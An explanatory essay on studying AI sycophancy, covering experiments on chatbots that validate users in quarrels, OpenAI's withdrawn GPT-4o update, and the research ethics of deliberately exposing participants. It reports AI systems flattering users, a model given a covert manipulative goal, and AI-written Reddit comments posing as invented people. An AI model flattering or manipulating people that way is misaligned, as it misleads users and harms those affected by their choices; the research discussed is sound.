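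Other evidence suggests that AI-completed surveys are rare on Prolific. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's own detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The lead researcher on that test works for Prolific. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat, but one of them also works for Prolific. Zhang and colleagues' results are more persuasive because they come from university researchers who tested seven platforms.

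A real person can also ask a chatbot for help with the answers. Sehgal and colleagues linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions and found such help in 1% of them. About 64% of the cases came from 5% of the workers. Help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate may be higher in live chats than in short surveys. Most of these workers also had other chatbots, whose use the researchers couldn't see.

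### Evidence from real users

Anthropic's analysis avoids many of the problems with paid participants because it covers people who brought their own questions to Claude. It shows what they asked and how Claude replied, but not what they did next. For example, the transcript wouldn't show whether the user who left a brother out of a birthday dinner apologized after getting an approving reply. Even if it did, nobody could know what that user would have done after a less approving one. Users who received validation may also have already differed from other users, for instance by arguing harder. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing users afterwards. Interviews could show what people did, but without random assignment they couldn't show that validation caused it.

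Before releasing its GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave some users the new version and compared them with users of the old one. Apart from the question of consent, this is about as close to real use as an experiment can get. The results suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

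The A/B test can't show an effect on decisions because the company measured only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. If a user sent an angry message on ChatGPT's advice and gave the reply a thumbs-up, that rating would have counted in the update's favour. The update also combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, so even a difference in users' decisions would not have shown that validation was responsible. For the same reason, the favourable ratings don't contradict the experiments in which people didn't prefer extra validation.

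### Experiments that would come closer

A study under way at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy could help separate the effects of what a chatbot tells people from the effects of how it tells them. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo first measure how sycophantic leading models are, then test how far different levels of sycophancy shift people's opinions, and finally examine the quality of people's decisions.

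The researchers distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. Suppose a user thinks a used car is worth $12,000 and the model's honest estimate is $9,000. Answering $11,000 would be numerical sycophancy, and praising the user's research while still answering $9,000 would be verbal sycophancy. The researchers vary both kinds in the AI's answers. If some participants get praise with an honest number, the study can test whether praise alone does harm. The researchers also ask how confident people are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice. Answers can be scored because the study focuses on economic decisions, but it doesn't cover quarrels.

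To find out what validation does in ordinary life, researchers would need a field experiment with users who agree to have their own chatbot's stance varied at random for several weeks. They would have to record:

- what the user was inclined to do before the first reply;
- the full conversation, the model version and anything the chatbot remembered;
- whom else the user asked for advice;
- what the user did in the following days, confirmed where possible by the other person;
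- how often people used the chatbot, and when they stopped.

Researchers should record what each user was first inclined to do, because a chatbot can't have changed the mind of somebody who had already decided to apologize. They should also track usage and follow up with people who stopped chatting. People who get annoyed and leave are part of the effect, and without them the results will describe only those who liked their chatbot.

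Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45% in the share of people who apologize, it would need about 1,560 quarrels in each of two groups. If users have ten conversations a week and 0.7% of them concern relationship problems, each user would produce about 0.28 such conversations in four weeks, so a four-week trial would need roughly 11,000 users. Many people would also refuse to take part. When Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records as well, 425 (55%) agreed. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 20,000 people. They would need far fewer if they recruited people in the middle of a quarrel.

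## How should ethics review treat conditions expected to harm participants?

An ethics board can reasonably approve a short chat with a validating AI, because the harm researchers expect is small for each person. Weeks of such chats call for more protection than the main three-week study describes. Both are ethically difficult because researchers predict the harm in advance. Cheng and colleagues hypothesized that validation would worsen people's judgments and intentions, assigned participants to a validating AI, and explained the assignment only afterwards. Patients in a drug trial can hope that the drug will help them, but participants in the live chats were offered only a $4 payment, and the researchers expected the chat to slightly worsen their judgment of their own quarrel.

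### The US rules, step by step

Federally funded research on people in the United States has to follow a regulation called the Common Rule (45 CFR part 46). *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2018) sets out how much review a study needs.

One exemption covers studies of "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to cause significant lasting damage. The researchers must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing, and the study must meet one of several privacy conditions. One of the rule's examples is having people divide a small amount of cash between themselves and someone else, which is similar to the dictator game in the economic experiment.

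A study that deceives participants loses this exemption unless they agree beforehand to being unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment on chatbots with hidden incentives. The researchers treated the deception as authorized in this way, but they also got approval from a review board and excluded extreme or illegal harms.

A study that isn't exempt goes to an institutional review board, a committee that includes at least one person from outside the institution. The board asks whether the study involves more than minimal risk, meaning more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine tests. A single experienced reviewer can approve many minimal-risk studies, but riskier ones need a vote at a meeting of the full board.

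To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study could produce. The board should ignore the long-range effects of applying the findings, so it should not reject a study because a company might learn from it that flattery increases sales.

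Researchers normally have to tell people the study's purpose and its foreseeable risks. A board can let them leave some of this out, but only if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it otherwise;
- the omission doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants get the missing information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Even then, people must receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part.

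To meet the first condition, researchers who want to hide the manipulation have to argue that its risk is minimal, even though they are running the study because they think validation is harmful. Both claims can be true. A half-point drop in willingness to make amends over an old quarrel is a small harm to one person, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small individual effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users.

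The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Warnings about validation didn't clearly change how people in the label experiment judged their quarrels, so researchers could probably mention the possibility of validation in the consent form and still find an effect. But the same result suggests that this disclosure would do little to protect participants, even though it would respect their right to choose.

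### A vignette, a live chat and three weeks of advice

Stanford's review board approved the experiments by both Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams. Their articles don't explain how the board classified each study, but the rule's wording suggests these answers:

| Design | What participants experience | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette study | One reply about an imagined quarrel | Probably, if they agree in advance to any deception |
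| Live chat | Eight turns about a real quarrel | Doubtful |
| Three-week study | Twelve chats about questionable decisions | No |

The vignette studies are the easiest case because the conflicts are imaginary, so participants' decisions don't affect real relationships. In Study 2b, however, the researchers falsely told some participants that a person had written an AI's reply. That study could be exempt only if participants had agreed to be misled.

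The three-week study's length alone disqualifies it from the exemption. HHS (2017) published an advisory committee's nonbinding recommendation that "brief" should mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. The committee considered a study that played music in nursing home rooms every night for two weeks and found the music benign but the study too long.

The committee's most useful example for the live chat is a fake dating app on which a member of the research team rejects every student. The students know that the researchers are withholding something, but the committee still refused the exemption because it expected many of them to feel shame and humiliation, even after the debriefing. A chatbot that spends eight turns calling someone's treatment of a sibling unjustified is a milder version of this, so the disapproving chatbot is more likely to prevent an exemption than the validating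 one.

Commercial models already tend to side with users, so a disapproving chatbot is more unusual than a validating one. A researcher could argue that validation is part of daily life, but the definition of minimal risk compares amounts of harm. A review board still has to ask how much harm a chat could do, however common such chats are. If being common were enough, it would become easier to expose participants to sycophancy as commercial products became more sycophantic.

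The approval criteria also omit risks to people other than participants. If the user who excluded a brother from a birthday dinner decides not to apologize, the brother bears part of the harm without having consented. Boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but those reports are made after the harm has occurred.

### Protections in the published studies

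Participants in all these experiments gave informed consent. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, everyday quarrels rather than clear-cut cases such as physical abuse or theft, partly to limit distress and avoid prompting harmful actions in real life. They instructed the chatbot never to propose actions unasked or request identifying information, and to offer to skip sensitive topics. They kept the conversations out of their public data. In the debriefing, they told participants whether their chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree.

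These are sensible precautions, but they have gaps. The ban on proposing actions ends as soon as the participant asks about one. If somebody types "Should I send him this angry message?", the chatbot may answer, and it is instructed to answer as someone who believes the participant did nothing wrong. The chatbot can skip sensitive topics only if it recognizes them, and the preprint doesn't mention anyone monitoring the chats live.

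The screening questions checked whether people had had a similar quarrel but did not check whether they were vulnerable. In one of the four examples, a partner is upset because the participant went to an ex's art show without telling them. Someone with a controlling partner might well recognize that situation, and would have had a 50% chance of discussing it with a chatbot instructed to call their conduct unacceptable. Screening for risk would therefore protect people from both chatbots.

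The stakes were higher in the three-week study, where the questionable decisions included unhealthy ways of coping. Users of the validating AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the other chatbots. The surveys also asked what people had done on the chatbot's advice, and their answers could have warned the researchers of trouble. The main text doesn't mention screening for risk, monitoring the answers for safety, debriefing participants or contacting them later. The protocol may have included these steps, since articles often leave such details out, but researchers who deliberately choose risky topics should report them in the main text.

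### Whether a debriefing undoes the effect

Telling people that feedback was made up doesn't always remove its influence. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had students try to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers admitted that the scores were invented, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers also explained how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it.

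A chatbot's verdict on a participant's quarrel is also invented feedback about the participant. After eight turns, participants whose chatbot sided with them have heard reasons why they were right, and may have thought of more. They will still remember those reasons after learning that software picked the chatbot's stance at random. Participants whose chatbot condemned them will also remember its reasons, and may go home feeling guilt they don't deserve.

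A more thorough correction can work, at least for a while. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the chatbot argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

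This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the deception left no trace. Participants in the other group, whose chatbot argued against the theory from the start, ended 12.1 points below their starting level. The misled group stopped about six points short of that:

12.1 − 5.8 = 6.3

With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, the difference was 9.7 points (12.9 versus 3.2). Some of the false belief may have survived, or the correction, which addressed specific false claims, may have been less persuasive than a full argument against the theory. Costello and colleagues also took the last rating right after telling people they had been misled, when the expected answer was obvious.

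It is unclear how long such corrections last. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations lowered belief in theories about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, only some analyses found lower belief in other conspiracy theories.

Correcting validation may be harder still, because there is often no false claim to rebut. A second chatbot can't fact-check "Keeping the dinner small was reasonable." It could explain how the brother might see things, but in an ambiguous quarrel nobody knows which view is correct. At most, researchers can try to return people to the view they held before the chat, which requires asking about it beforehand.

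Cheng and colleagues report no post-debriefing rating of how right participants thought they were. Adding one would take each participant a few seconds, and repeating it two weeks later would show whether the correction lasted. If the ratings show no lasting correction, a board shouldn't count the debriefing as a safeguard.

### Facebook, Reddit and company tests

The participants in the validation studies at least knew they were in an experiment. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. Some users saw fewer positive posts from friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, an effect of about d = 0.02.

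The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's review board had decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. A board might well have waived consent for effects this small if asked, but no board weighed the risks beforehand and no one debriefed the users.

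Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

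An ethics committee had reviewed the Zurich project, while the Facebook experiment fell into a gap between company and university oversight. A review protects participants only if someone can enforce it. Under the Common Rule, US review boards can require changes, reject a study, or suspend one that causes unexpected serious harm.

Most company experiments never reach such a board. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, so a company that tests its own product with its own money usually falls outside it. The rule also defines research as work meant to produce generalizable knowledge, so a company can argue that its test isn't research because it only wants to know which version to release. OpenAI could therefore test its more sycophantic GPT-4o update on users without the kind of review that Stanford required for 800 paid volunteers.

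Companies can still choose to have their experiments reviewed. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, some of whom talked to a model with a covert goal. An internal committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Such a committee is less independent than an outside one, but it can ask about risk and consent, which nobody did on behalf of Facebook's users.

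### For and against deliberate exposure

The best argument for deliberately exposing participants to AI validation is that experiments can establish the harm better than any other method, including analysis of real chats. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots that tend to take their side, so twenty minutes with one more adds little exposure, and the results can help reduce it for everyone else. Cheng and colleagues present their experiments as a model for studying harmful AI behaviour at low risk to participants.

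Predictions of harm can also be wrong. A board that treated the expert forecasts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey as fact might have blocked the study that refuted them. Medical researchers justify assigning patients to different treatments by pointing to genuine uncertainty about which is better, and there was similar uncertainty about validation when these experiments began.

This justification weakens as evidence accumulates. When Ibrahim and colleagues ran the label experiment, Cheng and colleagues had already reported their results on quarrels, but every participant still received the validating AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had a good reason, since they were testing whether warnings could protect people, and they debriefed everyone. Someone who only wanted to repeat the original comparison would have a weaker case.

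The value of the knowledge does not justify every exposure to harm. Researchers established that smoking kills without assigning anyone to smoke. They followed smokers and non-smokers for years, and ran trials that offered some smokers help with quitting. A trial that assigned suicidal people to a chatbot that affirmed their plans would answer an important question, but no board should approve it, because participants could die.

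For ordinary quarrels, the argument for exposure seems to me... stronger than the argument against it.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Excluding people at risk is the most direct protection. For *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers in Hong Kong excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was having treatment. They also used hypothetical scenarios and gave participants the best answer to each one in the debriefing. Screening relies on people reporting their problems honestly. It also leaves out the people for whom validation may be most dangerous, so a finding of little harm among healthy volunteers doesn't show that validation is safe for them.

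Stopping rules protect participants whom screening misses. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants were exposed to AI output that insulted their educational background. Researchers trained in counseling psychology watched for distress and could end a session. Participants could ask for free counseling for a week afterwards, and none reported lasting distress.

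A three-week study could monitor participants through its own surveys, since nobody could watch thousands of online chats this closely. If a participant reported planning something hard to reverse, such as ending a friendship on the chatbot's advice, the software could pause the sessions until a researcher had read the conversation. The researchers could also compare the groups each week and stop the trial if one was clearly doing worse. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, but stopping by mistake would lose only data. Pausing sessions would also change the treatment for some participants, so the researchers would have to include them in the analysis and report how often it happened.

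A corrective conversation suits studies in which the chatbot makes false claims. If the first chat was about a quarrel, a second could explain the other person's side and why the first chatbot's arguments may still feel convincing. This should come after the main ratings so it doesn't affect the results.

The safest design gives one group the default model and the other a less validating version, so that nobody gets more validation than an ordinary product provides. Zhao and colleagues similarly assigned people to give up AI assistants rather than use them more. Testing a less validating version also shows developers whether toning down a current product would help.

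Its main cost is size. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the one on repair intention in the live chats (d = 0.26) takes about 230 people per group. If the default model and the less validating one differed by half as much, detecting the difference would take about 930 per group, but each participant would face less risk.

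This design can't show what would happen if a company made its chatbot more flattering. To test that, researchers still have to add validation. A review board could ask them to start with one short chat, check whether the debriefing works, and move on to repeated chats only if it does.
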